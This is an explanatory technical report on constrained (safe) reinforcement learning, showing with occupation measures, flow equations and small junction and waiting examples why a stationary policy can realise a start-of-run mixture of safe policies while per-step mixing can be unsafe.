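# Can one stationary policy reproduce a mixture of two safe policies? Occupation measures in constrained reinforcement learning

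## Policies, safety costs and three ways of mixing two policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. When some behaviour is dangerous or expensive, engineers use constrained, or safe, reinforcement learning, which also requires the agent to keep the expected damage below a set limit. Suppose a designer has two policies (rules of behaviour) that both meet this requirement, and tosses a coin before each run to decide which one the agent follows. Can a single policy that depends only on the agent's current situation achieve the same average reward and damage without that coin toss?

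### Decision processes with safety costs

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which dates from the 1950s. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A starting distribution gives the probability of each first state. A run is one sequence of states and actions from the start onwards; many authors call it a "trajectory", or an "episode" if it has a fixed length. Most of what follows needs only the simplest case, with finitely many states and actions.

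A run can go on for ever, and its total reward can then grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which shrinks the reward at step t by γ to the power t. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is

V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over all runs that π can produce. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

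The constrained version adds safety costs. In the definition now in common use, given in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), each of m cost functions c₁, …, cₘ has its own limit d₁, …, dₘ, and a policy is safe if its expected discounted total of every cost cᵢ is at most dᵢ. The designer looks for the safe policy with the highest expected reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gives staying within a region and not running out of battery as examples of requirements. It writes each requirement as an additional reward that must reach a minimum, which is equivalent to a cost limit with the sign reversed. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on constrained Markov decision processes, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives. *CORMA* (2026),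 a method for learning under several constraints from recorded data, also sets a separate budget for each cost, but it adds the costs up over a fixed number of steps without discounting.

These bounds apply to averages. A policy with an expected cost of 0.1 may incur no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 1 in the tenth. A limit on every run is stricter, and a bound on the average does not in general enforce it. The one exception is when costs are never negative and the bound is zero. The agent then incurs no cost in any run, apart from events of probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) builds its method on this exception.

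### Kinds of policy

In its most general form, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far in the run. Such a policy is called history-dependent. A stationary policy gives each action a probability π(a | s) that depends only on the current state and is the same at every time step. A stationary policy is deterministic if one action has probability 1 in each state, and randomised otherwise. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, warn that the field has no standard terminology for types of policy and that authors disagree on whether "stationary" rules out randomness. In this report, stationary policies may be randomised.

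Without constraints, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, but adding a constraint can make randomness necessary. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example with two states, left and right. Staying left earns nothing. Moving from left to right earns +1 on the main reward but −1 on a second reward, whose expected total must not fall below zero. An agent already on the right stays there and earns +1 on both. Let the discount factor be zero, so that only the first step counts, and let the agent start on the left with probability 3/4. Always moving brings the second reward to −3/4 + 1/4 = −1/2, which breaks the constraint. Never moving satisfies it, but the main reward is then only 1/4. If the agent on the left moves with probability 1/3, the second reward is exactly zero and the main reward is 1/2, twice what the best permitted deterministic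 policy achieves.

The outcome profile of a policy is the list of its expected reward and each of its expected safety costs. Two policies with the same profile are equally good and equally safe on average, even if their individual runs look nothing alike.

### The junction task

A toy problem with two junctions shows how mixing can go wrong. The agent starts at junction 1, where action a leads to junction 2 and action b leads to a harmless ending Y. At junction 2, action a leads to another harmless ending, X, and action b leads to a hazard H. Nothing that happens after the agent reaches X, Y or H matters. The step into X earns a reward of 1, the step into H has a safety cost of 1, and all other rewards and safety costs are zero. The bound on the safety cost is zero, so the agent must never reach H.

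Policy A always plays a. It passes through both junctions and ends in X. Policy B always plays b, so it goes straight to Y. Neither reaches H, so both are safe. Policy B would step into the hazard at junction 2, but an agent following B never gets there.

Now a designer wants half of each. What happens depends on what "half" means.

### Three things called mixing

One way is to toss a coin once, before the run starts, and follow the chosen policy throughout. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) and *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) both define a mixture of policies this way. Below, "mixture" means this start-of-run mixture unless stated otherwise. The probability of any run is the weighted average of its probabilities under the two policies, so expected rewards and costs average in the same way. In the junction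 task, a fair coin sends half the runs to X and half to Y, and none reaches H.

Another way is to toss the coin afresh at every step. This amounts to averaging the action probabilities of the two policies in each state, and the result is itself a stationary policy:

π(a | s) = w π₁(a | s) + (1 − w) π₂(a | s)

where w is the weight on the first policy. It looks like the obvious candidate for a single policy that replaces the mixture. In the junction task it is unsafe. With a fair coin the agent goes on to junction 2 in half of the runs, and there the second toss sends half of those into the hazard. A quarter of all runs end in H, although both policies are harmless. Changing the weight does not repair this. If the coin picks A with probability w, the agent reaches H with probability w(1 − w), which is above zero for every real mixture and largest for the fair coin.

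| Policy in the junction task | Ends in X | Ends in Y | Ends in H | Expected reward (γ = 0.9) | Expected safety cost (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin at the start of the run | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Fair coin at every step | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

This happens because per-step mixing lets policy A take the agent to a state where policy B was never meant to act. Hazan and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the share of time an agent spends in each state is not a linear function of its action probabilities. In an environment with six states and two actions, they average the action probabilities of two policies, and the averaged policy spreads the agent less evenly over the states at the second step than the two originals do on average. The same non-linearity causes the problem with the hazard.

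Per-step mixing is harmless in some settings. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that must earn at least a minimum expected reward in every episode while it is still learning. The agent has a trusted baseline policy and a more ambitious one that may fall short of the minimum. The paper's StepMix algorithm builds a sequence of policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the ambitious policy afterwards, then applies per-step mixing to two neighbours in that sequence. Neighbours differ at only one time step, so the coin matters only once per episode, and it makes no difference whether the agent tosses it at that step or at the start. In the junction task, A and B differ at both junctions, so this protection is missing. The paper also proposes EpsMix, which tosses the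 coin at the start of each episode. EpsMix has the same performance guarantees, but the policy it selects for an episode may be below the minimum, because only the average over the coin toss has to meet it.

Papers use the term "mixture policy" for different kinds of mixing. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) uses it for the per-step version, but the agent never acts on that policy. The method only estimates its value from data that another policy has produced. In *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) distinguish episodic mixtures, step mixtures and a third kind, action mixtures, in which several models jointly produce each action.

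People who work with neural networks often mix two trained models by averaging their parameters, the numbers inside each network, and running the result. This involves no coin toss, and because a network's output is not linear in its parameters, the merged model need not behave like either kind of mixture. Choudhary and Chaudhary (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two versions of a small language model, one trained to grade how harmful a request is and the other to refuse manipulative prompts. Under all four merging methods they tried, the merged model still refused 81–85% of manipulative prompts, but its accuracy at grading harm fell to 12.9% or less. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merging can produce unsafe behaviour that neither original model had.

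### The question and its premises

A mixture of two safe policies is always safe in expected cost, because the average of two numbers below a bound is also below it. But the mixture itself is not a stationary policy, because an agent at junction 2 has to know how the coin fell, and in general the current state does not contain that information. Given two safe policies π₁ and π₂ and a weight w between 0 and 1, is there a stationary policy whose outcome profile equals w times the profile of π₁ plus (1 − w) times the profile of π₂ in every entry?

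A single stationary policy is more practical than a mixture because there is no coin result to store during the run and only one model to test and deploy. The saving grows with the number of policies. Some training methods reach their guarantees by averaging all the policies they passed through, and *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) notes that storing them all is often infeasible for large neural networks. However, the single policy will usually still have to randomise. Feinberg and Shwartz note in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) that a randomised stationary policy may need infinitely many random choices over time, whereas a mixture of two deterministic policies needs only one.

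For discounted costs and an agent that sees the full state, the answer is yes. It depends on five premises, and each of them can fail or need repair in some setting of practical interest:

1. The outcome profile is linear in the occupation measure, which is the expected discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action. As Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, put it, two policies with the same occupation measure have the same expected total for every reward function. A limit on single runs is not of this form.
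2. The achievable occupation measures form a convex set: any weighted average of two of them is again the occupation measure of some policy.
3. A stationary policy realises each member of that set. Without discounting, this and the previous premise need a fresh look.
4. The agent can represent that policy and learn it. A neural network of limited size may be unable to express the required probabilities, and a training procedure may settle on something else.
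5. The agent sees the state. A robot with a single camera often cannot tell two states apart, and must then act in the same way in both if it has no memory.

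## Occupation measures and the policy that realises a mixture

To avoid the hazard that per-step mixing creates in the junction task, a method for combining two policies must account for how much time the agent would spend in each state under each policy. The occupation measure records this time and turns the question about mixtures into one about linear equations.

### Counting discounted time

Let P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) be the probability that an agent following a policy π is in state s at step t and takes action a there. The occupation measure of π is

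d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The powers of γ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ brings the total over all states and actions to 1, and d(s, a) is a share of the agent's discounted time. The occupation of a state, d(s), is the sum of d(s, a) over all actions. (From here on, d is always an occupation measure and never a cost limit.) Terms and conventions vary. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, list "state-action frequency", "visitation measure" and "on-policy distribution" as names for the same thing, and Denardo and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their entries add up to 1/(1 − γ).

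Discounting can be treated as a risk of interruption, where a run breaks off after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the run lasts ten steps on average. The occupation measure d(s, a) is the probability that s and a are the last state and action before the break. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, mention this interpretation, which makes every discounted problem a special case of a task that ends.

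Some tasks, such as a board game or a delivery, always end by themselves and need no discounting. The natural quantity is then the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before the end:

N(s, a) = Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The end itself does not count as a state here. Unlike a share, N(s, a) can exceed 1.

Expected costs are weighted sums of these numbers. At step t the expected cost is the sum of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) c(s, a) over all pairs of state and action. Discounting this and adding it up over the steps gives

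expected discounted cost = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s, a) c(s, a)

and the expected reward follows in the same way, with r in place of c. In the undiscounted case the total is Σ N(s, a) c(s, a). Two policies with the same occupation measure therefore have the same outcome profile, whatever the designer decides to reward or to charge for. The reverse is true as well. If two occupation measures differ at some pair (s, a), a cost function that charges 1 for that pair and nothing for any other gives the two policies different expected costs.

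A mixture has an occupation measure too. Since the probabilities of its runs are weighted averages, so are its shares of discounted time:

d_mix(s, a) = w d₁(s, a) + (1 − w) d₂(s, a)

where w is the weight on π₁, and d₁ and d₂ are the occupation measures of π₁ and π₂. It remains to show that some stationary policy has this same occupation measure. With finitely many states and actions, the proof takes three steps.

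### Every policy satisfies the flow equations

Whenever the agent is in a state, either the run started there or the agent has just arrived. Write μ(s) for the probability that a run starts in state s. For every state s′,

d(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. These are the flow equations, one for each state. In the junction task, for example, an agent following policy B is at junction 1 for a share 0.1 of its discounted time and in the ending Y for the rest. The flow into Y comes from junction 1 and from Y itself, because the agent stays there, so the equation for Y reads 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9).

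To derive them, note that the probability of being in s′ at step 0 is μ(s′), and that for every later step

P(sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Multiply both sides by (1 − γ)γᵗ⁺¹ and add up over all t. The left side becomes d(s′) without its contribution from step 0, which is (1 − γ)μ(s′). The right side becomes γ times the sum of P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a), and the equation follows.

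The argument holds however the agent chooses its actions, even if it uses the whole history of the run, a clock, or a coin tossed beforehand. Memory changes how often the agent takes action a in state s at step t, but the probabilities P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) already include that effect. History-dependent policies and mixtures therefore satisfy the same equations as stationary policies.

### Every solution belongs to a stationary policy

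Now suppose that someone hands over a table of non-negative numbers d(s, a) that solves the flow equations, without saying where it came from. Adding up the equations over all states shows that its entries sum to 1. Define a stationary policy by division:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s)

In a state with d(s) = 0, the ratio d(s, a) / d(s) is undefined, and the action probabilities π(a | s) can be chosen arbitrarily. The identity d(s, a) = π(a | s) d(s) then holds in every state.

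It is not yet clear that π has the occupation measure d, because the agent's actions influence which states it visits, and π might visit them in other proportions than the table requires. To rule this out, put π(a | s) d(s) in place of d(s, a) in the flow equations:

d(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P_π(s′ | s) d(s)

Here P_π(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step under π, and the sum is over states only. For a fixed π, this is a linear system with one unknown per state. The table satisfies it, and by the previous step, so does the true state occupation of π.

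There is only one solution. Take two of them and let e(s) be their difference in state s. The starting terms cancel, which leaves

e(s′) = γ Σ P_π(s′ | s) e(s)

Redistributing the differences according to P_π cannot increase the sum of their absolute values, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. The sum is therefore at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. This means the state occupations agree, and multiplying both by π(a | s) shows that the full tables agree too. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) uses the same shrinking argument for continuous state spaces, and Müller and Montúfar state the uniqueness result for finite ones.

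For a task that always ends, N satisfies the flow equations with γ replaced by 1 and the factor 1 − γ removed. The ending of the task now shrinks the difference between two solutions, as γ did before, because the share of runs still going after n steps falls to zero as n grows. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove a more general version in which some policies may go on forever. They show that any occupation measure with a finite total belongs to the stationary policy obtained by division. This can fail when the total is infinite.

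### Averages of solutions are solutions

Suppose d₁ and d₂ both solve the flow equations. If we multiply the equations for d₁ by w and those for d₂ by 1 − w, and add them, the starting terms again combine to (1 − γ)μ(s′) because the weights add up to 1. The average w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂ is therefore also a solution, and it has no negative entries.

By the previous step, the mixture's occupation measure is also the occupation measure of a stationary policy, called the realising policy of the mixture. This policy has the same expected reward and expected safety costs as the mixture. If π₁ and π₂ are both safe, so is the realising policy.

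The same proof covers mixtures of any finite number of policies. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* extends it to any average of discounted occupation measures, including one over infinitely many policies. The proof also covers some requirements that are not limits on an expected total. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) allows any constraint that is a convex function of the occupation measure. In one example, an agent in a small grid world may diverge from a model policy by at most 0.1 bits on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. If two policies satisfy a convex constraint, the average of their occupation measures satisfies it too, and so does the policy that realises that average.

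The theorem is also useful in proofs. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to show that, if no safe policy achieves the highest possible reward, the best safe policy has an expected cost equal to the bound. Suppose instead that the bound is 10, the best safe policy has an expected cost of 8, and another policy has a higher expected reward but an expected cost of 18. A mixture that gives the second policy a weight of 0.2 has an expected cost of exactly 10 and a higher expected reward than the first policy. By the theorem, some stationary policy has the same expected cost and reward as the mixture, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy was the best safe one.

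### Where the theorem comes from

The use of occupation measures in place of policies is almost as old as the Markov decision process. Müller and Montúfar trace it to papers by Manne and De Ghellinck in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963, which turned the search for an optimal policy into a linear program, meaning the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the numbers d(s, a), and the constraints are the flow equations and d(s, a) ≥ 0. A safety bound adds one more linear inequality. Dividing each d(s, a) in the solution by the sum over all actions in state s gives the policy. The points that satisfy the flow equations and d(s, a) ≥ 0 form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, whose corners belong to deterministic stationary policies. The usual reference for this is Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on finite decision processes.

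*A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* (Borkar, 1988) extended the theory to countably many states. It shows that stationary randomised policies achieve every occupation measure that any policy can achieve, and that these measures form a compact convex set. The proof compares expected costs and does not rely on the uniqueness of a solution. In outline, choose any cost function and let g(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards under the policy obtained by division. For an agent that starts with the original policy, compare switching to the new policy at step t with switching one step later. The expected costs of these two plans may differ at any given step, but the differences cancel when discounted and summed over all steps, because the new policy's action probabilities in each state are the discounted average of the original agent's action probabilities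 there. Switching at the start therefore has the same expected discounted cost as never switching.

Altman's work in the 1990s made this the standard method for problems with constraints. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that stationary policies are optimal for discounted constrained problems with countably many states. It computes these policies from a linear program with infinitely many unknowns, which it approximates with finite linear programs. Piunovskiy and Zhang credit Altman's 1999 monograph with the result that, for countable state spaces, every finite occupation measure is generated by the stationary policy obtained from it by division.

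The equivalence was extended to continuous state spaces before 2023, at least for discounted costs. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states the discounted result for a very general class of state spaces, including continuous ones. It refers to a 2012 paper by Feinberg and Rothblum, and observes that Borkar's proof carries over because it needs no continuity of the transition probabilities. *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) nevertheless states that textbooks have reported the equivalence for countable spaces for decades, but that an extension to continuous ones "has resisted until now".

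### The mixture formula

When π₁ and π₂ are themselves stationary, d₁(s, a) equals d₁(s) π₁(a | s), and likewise for π₂. Dividing the mixture's occupation of each pair by its occupation of the state gives

π(a | s) = [ w d₁(s) π₁(a | s) + (1 − w) d₂(s) π₂(a | s) ] / [ w d₁(s) + (1 − w) d₂(s) ]

The realising policy averages the two policies' action probabilities, as per-step mixing does, but with weights that differ from state to state. Each policy gets more weight in the states it visits often. If only π₁ visits a state, the realising policy matches π₁ there.

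The weight on π₁ in state s is the probability that the coin picked π₁, given that the mixture's run broke off in s. By Bayes' rule, this probability is w d₁(s) divided by w d₁(s) + (1 − w) d₂(s). The realising policy uses it where per-step mixing uses w, since a stationary policy can depend on the current state but not on the coin flip itself.

In states that neither policy visits, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The theorem allows any choice there, since an agent following the realising policy never reaches them either. In practice, estimation errors or changes in the environment may still lead the agent to these states, so a cautious action is the sensible choice. Choosing uniformly among all actions would send half of all arrivals at junction 2 into the hazard.

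For the fair coin in the junction task, the formula gives the answer at once. Both policies are at junction 1 at step 0 and never return, so they have equal weight there, and the agent plays a with probability 1/2. At junction 2 only policy A has any occupation, so the agent always plays a and never reaches H. Its runs end in X and Y in the same proportions as the mixture's. The undiscounted count N leads to the same policy. The shares of discounted time for γ = 0.9 are:

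| State and action | Policy A | Policy B | Mixture and realising policy | Per-step mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1, a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Junction 1, b | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Junction 2, a | 0.09 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.0225 |
| Junction 2, b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| X | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.2025 |
| Y | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2025 |

The step into X earns a reward of 1, so the realising policy's expected reward is 0.045/(1 − 0.9) = 0.45, the same as the mixture's.

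### The waiting task

The junction task is unusually easy because the agent never visits a state twice before the end. A second example has only two states. In state 1 the agent can stay or move to state 2, which it never leaves. One policy always stays in state 1, and the other moves at once. What single policy realises a half-and-half mixture of the two when γ = 0.9?

An agent that stays for ever has d(1, stay) = 1. An agent that moves at once spends only step 0 in state 1, so d(1, move) = 0.1 and d(2) = 0.9. Averaging gives the mixture:

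d(1, stay) = 0.5, d(1, move) = 0.05, d(2) = 0.45

The realising policy moves with probability 0.05/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1/11 at every step.

Under that policy, the agent is still in state 1 at step t with probability (10/11)ᵗ. Its discounted share of time in state 1 is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 10/11) = 0.55, and its share in state 2 is 0.45, the same as in the mixture. Under per-step mixing, the agent leaves state 1 with probability 1/2 at each step, so its share in state 2 is about 0.82. If each step in state 2 costs 1, the expected discounted cost is 4.5 for both the mixture and the realising policy, and about 8.2 for per-step mixing.

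The probability of moving is only 1/11 because an agent that stays for ever accounts for ten times as much of the time in state 1 as an agent that moves at once, so an agent found in state 1 is probably one that stays. Per-step mixing does not use this evidence, and it tosses the coin again after every decision to stay, until the agent eventually moves.

For every history-dependent policy, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and the time, and has the same probabilities of states and actions at every step. Piunovskiy and Zhang call this general result the Derman–Strauch lemma. In the waiting task, that policy moves with probability 1/2 at step 0 and never afterwards. A stationary policy cannot depend on the time, so to match the mixture's discounted total it has to spread the same discounted amount of moving over the whole run. As a result, it reaches state 2 later on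 average in the runs that get there.

If runs have a fixed number of steps, the policy usually has to depend on the step as well as the state. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) keep a separate occupation measure for each step and divide it by its state totals to get that step's action probabilities in each state. Their algorithm runs a series of policies, all of them safe with high probability, averages their occupation measures and returns the policy that corresponds to the average.

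A designer can also estimate the realising policy from recorded runs of the mixture by calculating, for each state, the share of visits in which the agent took each action. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) similarly describes the occupation measure as the distribution of the samples that a policy collects. But a visit at step t has to count with weight γᵗ. Suppose the recorded runs of the waiting task last 100 steps and the designer counts all visits equally. A staying agent then contributes 100 visits to state 1 for every one from a moving agent, so the estimated probability of moving is 1/101. With γ = 0.9, a policy that moves this rarely spends a share of only 0.08 in state 2, instead of the mixture's 0.45.

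### When two policies differ in one state

Per-step mixing gives the wrong result in both examples. In the junction task it leads to a hazard that neither policy ever reaches. In the waiting task it produces a share of 0.82, which is wrong but still lies between the original policies' shares of 0 and 0.9. The share stays in this range because the two policies disagree in only one state.

The mixture formula explains why this matters. Suppose π₁ and π₂ agree everywhere except in state z. Averaging two equal numbers changes nothing, whatever the weights, so outside z the realising policy of any mixture is the same as both originals. In z, it picks π₁'s action probabilities with weight

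λ = w d₁(z) / [ w d₁(z) + (1 − w) d₂(z) ]

As w goes from 0 to 1, so does λ, without gaps. Every per-step mixture of the two policies is therefore the realising policy of some start-of-run mixture, but with another weight. It stays on the straight line between the two occupation measures, so per-step mixing of two safe policies that differ in a single state is always safe. (If neither policy visits z, the two occupation measures are identical and there is nothing to prove.)

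Müller and Montúfar prove this as a proposition and calculate how fast the occupation measure moves along the line. If per-step mixing gives π₁ a weight of λ, the result lies a fraction

c(λ) = λ d_λ(z) / d₁(z)

of the way from π₂ to π₁, where d_λ(z) is the occupation of z under the per-step mixture. In the waiting task, with π₁ as the policy that moves at once, this comes to 10λ/(1 + 9λ).

| Probability of moving at each step | Share of time in state 2 | Weight on "move at once" in the equivalent start-of-run mixture |
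|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/11 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 1/2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 3/4 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

Most of the change happens at small probabilities. If the agent can visit z at most once per run, the action it takes there cannot affect how often it is in z. Then d_λ(z) equals d₁(z) and c(λ) equals λ, so per-step mixing agrees exactly with the coin toss at the start.

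Denardo and colleagues work in the opposite direction, splitting a policy that randomises in one state into policies that each fix one action in that state. Their formula for the weights simplifies an earlier one by Altman.

If the two policies differ in more than one state, the path is usually curved. Müller and Montúfar show that if two policies differ in k states, each entry of the occupation measure is a ratio of two polynomials in λ of degree at most k. In the junction task k is 2, and the share of time in the hazard is 0.81 λ(1 − λ). This share is zero at both ends of the path and positive everywhere in between, so the path cannot be straight.

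This is consistent with a classical result that may seem to contradict it. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) study long-run averages under a single cost limit. They prove that an optimal policy either is deterministic or chooses between two deterministic policies by tossing a biased coin at every step. They adjust the coin's bias until the average cost exactly meets the limit, rather than taking it from a start-of-run mixture, and a continuity argument guarantees that such a bias exists. In every state, both policies also choose actions that are optimal for the same penalised reward, which is the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, so any per-step mixture of the two is optimal for it as well.

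A footnote in the paper warns that it is "tempting-but erroneous" to expect the long-run behaviour of the two policies to average with the same weights as their actions. It adds that if two policies of equal value lack this special property, their per-step mixture can be worse than either. In the junction task, for example, per-step mixing would sometimes use B's bad action at junction 2, even if the reward for ending Y were high enough to make A and B equally good from the start. In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross report that an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state, which brings their result back to the case of the straight line.

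### What the realising policy depends on

Unlike the coin toss at the start of the run, computing the realising policy requires knowledge of the environment, because the occupations d₁(s) and d₂(s) in the mixture formula depend on the starting distribution, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In the waiting task, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the probability of moving from 1/11 to 1/101. If γ stays at 0.9 but each attempt to move fails half the time, the correct probability is 2/13. An agent that kept using 1/11 would spend a share of 0.29 in state 2, compared with 0.41 for the mixture.

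The proofs by Borkar and by Denardo and colleagues both depend on a fixed starting distribution. Borkar shows that, without constraints, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting point. A policy that realises a mixture has no such guarantee, and if the starting distribution changes, it can become more dangerous than either policy in the mixture.

Suppose that one run in ten of the junction task starts at junction 2 and that the designer accepts an expected safety cost of up to 0.1. Policy B steps into the hazard in a tenth of its runs, which is just within the bound, and policy A never does. If the mixture chooses between A and B with a fair coin, the realising policy still plays a with probability 1/2 at junction 1, but at junction 2 it has to reproduce B's occasional mistakes, so it plays b there with probability 10/101. If the designer later uses the realising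 policy where every run starts at junction 1, it ends in the hazard in about 5% of its runs, although A, B and their mixture would never enter it.

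## Several safety bounds at once

Most systems have more than one limit, such as a delivery robot with separate bounds on collisions, battery use and noise. Two policies can satisfy all three bounds in very different ways. The realising policy of their mixture also satisfies them, however many bounds there are, because it has the same expected total as the mixture for every cost. If a designer adds another bound later, the same realising policy will satisfy it as long as both original policies do.

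### The shape of the achievable outcomes

With K safety costs, an outcome profile consists of K + 1 numbers. Each is a weighted sum of the entries of the occupation measure, with fixed weights such as c(s, a)/(1 − γ), so the map from occupation measures to profiles is linear. In a finite problem, the occupation measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. A linear map turns a polytope into another polytope, so the profiles form one too. Each corner of this second polytope is the profile of some deterministic policy, although other deterministic policies may have profiles in its interior.

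In the junction task, an agent that never randomises ends in X, Y or H. With γ = 0.9, these outcomes have (expected reward, expected safety cost) profiles of (0.9, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0.9), respectively. All other policies, including those that use memory, have profiles in the triangle with these points as corners. The fair per-step mixture of A and B has the profile (0.225, 0.225).

Each bound makes a straight cut through this shape and removes everything on the unsafe side. The remaining shape is convex after any number of cuts, so it contains the straight line between any two safe profiles. In the junction task, the bound of zero removes the whole triangle except its bottom edge, which runs from A to B. Every point on that edge is the profile of a mixture of A and B, and of the stationary policy that realises the mixture.

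### Two unsafe policies with a safe mixture

With several bounds, a mixture can be safe even if neither of its policies is. Suppose a whole fleet of robots faces the junction task, and X and Y are parking areas that can each take at most 60% of the fleet. The designer now caps the probability of ending in X at 0.6, caps Y at 0.6 as well, and keeps the cap on H at zero. (The task always ends, so these costs need no discounting.)

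| Policy in the junction task | Ends in X (cap 0.6) | Ends in Y (cap 0.6) | Ends in H (cap 0) | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Fair coin at the start, or its realising policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Fair coin at every step | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | no |

Policy A overfills X and policy B overfills Y, but any mixture that gives A a weight from 0.4 to 0.6 respects all three caps. The stationary policy that takes action a with that same probability at junction 1 and always takes action a at junction 2 also respects them. A designer who discards every policy that breaks a bound can therefore miss safe combinations.

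This cannot happen with a single bound, because the average of two numbers above a limit is also above it. For the same reason, mixing does not help if both policies break the same bound. If they break different bounds, we can test for a safe mixture by taking a weighted sum of the bounds, with non-negative weights. A safe mixture must satisfy this combined bound, so at least one of its policies must too. For example, if the caps on X and Y are 0.4 instead of 0.6, the combined cap with weights of 1 is 0.8. Policies A and B both have a combined total of 1, so no mixture of them is safe. Conversely, if every choice of weights leaves at least one policy within the combined bound, some mixture of the policies is safe. This follows from a standard separation theorem for convex sets.

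### How much randomness the bounds require

If two deterministic policies choose different actions in a thousand states that both of them visit, the stationary policy that realises their mixture has to randomise in all thousand. A designer who cares only about the reward and K listed costs can use a policy that randomises in far fewer states.

This follows from the linear program for the best safe policy, which has one flow equation for each state and one inequality for each of the K bounds. If the program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of positive entries d(s, a) is at most the number of these constraints. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one positive entry, while the equation for an unvisited state becomes 0 = 0 and does not count. At most K positive entries therefore remain beyond one per visited state, so some optimal stationary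 policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic policy would. With one bound, it randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Feinberg and Shwartz proved the general result in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, which allows countably many states and infinite, but compact, sets of actions.

A similar count applies when a designer wants to match the profile of a given mixture exactly. The program then replaces the K bounds with K + 1 equations, one for each entry of the profile, so some stationary policy with at most K + 1 extra actions matches the profile. For the reward and a single cost, that means at most two extra actions instead of a thousand. But this policy agrees with the mixture only on the quantities in the profile, so it may break a bound that the designer adds later.

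Denardo and colleagues credit Feinberg and Shwartz with showing that, if any safe policy exists, some mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal. Denardo and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that the policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next in only one state.

To build such a chain, their algorithm splits a randomised policy into deterministic ones. It starts with any deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomised policy also uses, and gives it the largest weight for which its weighted occupation measure never exceeds that of the randomised policy. Subtracting this weighted measure leaves at least one of the chosen actions with zero measure in its state. The algorithm then switches to another action in that state and repeats with the remaining measure.

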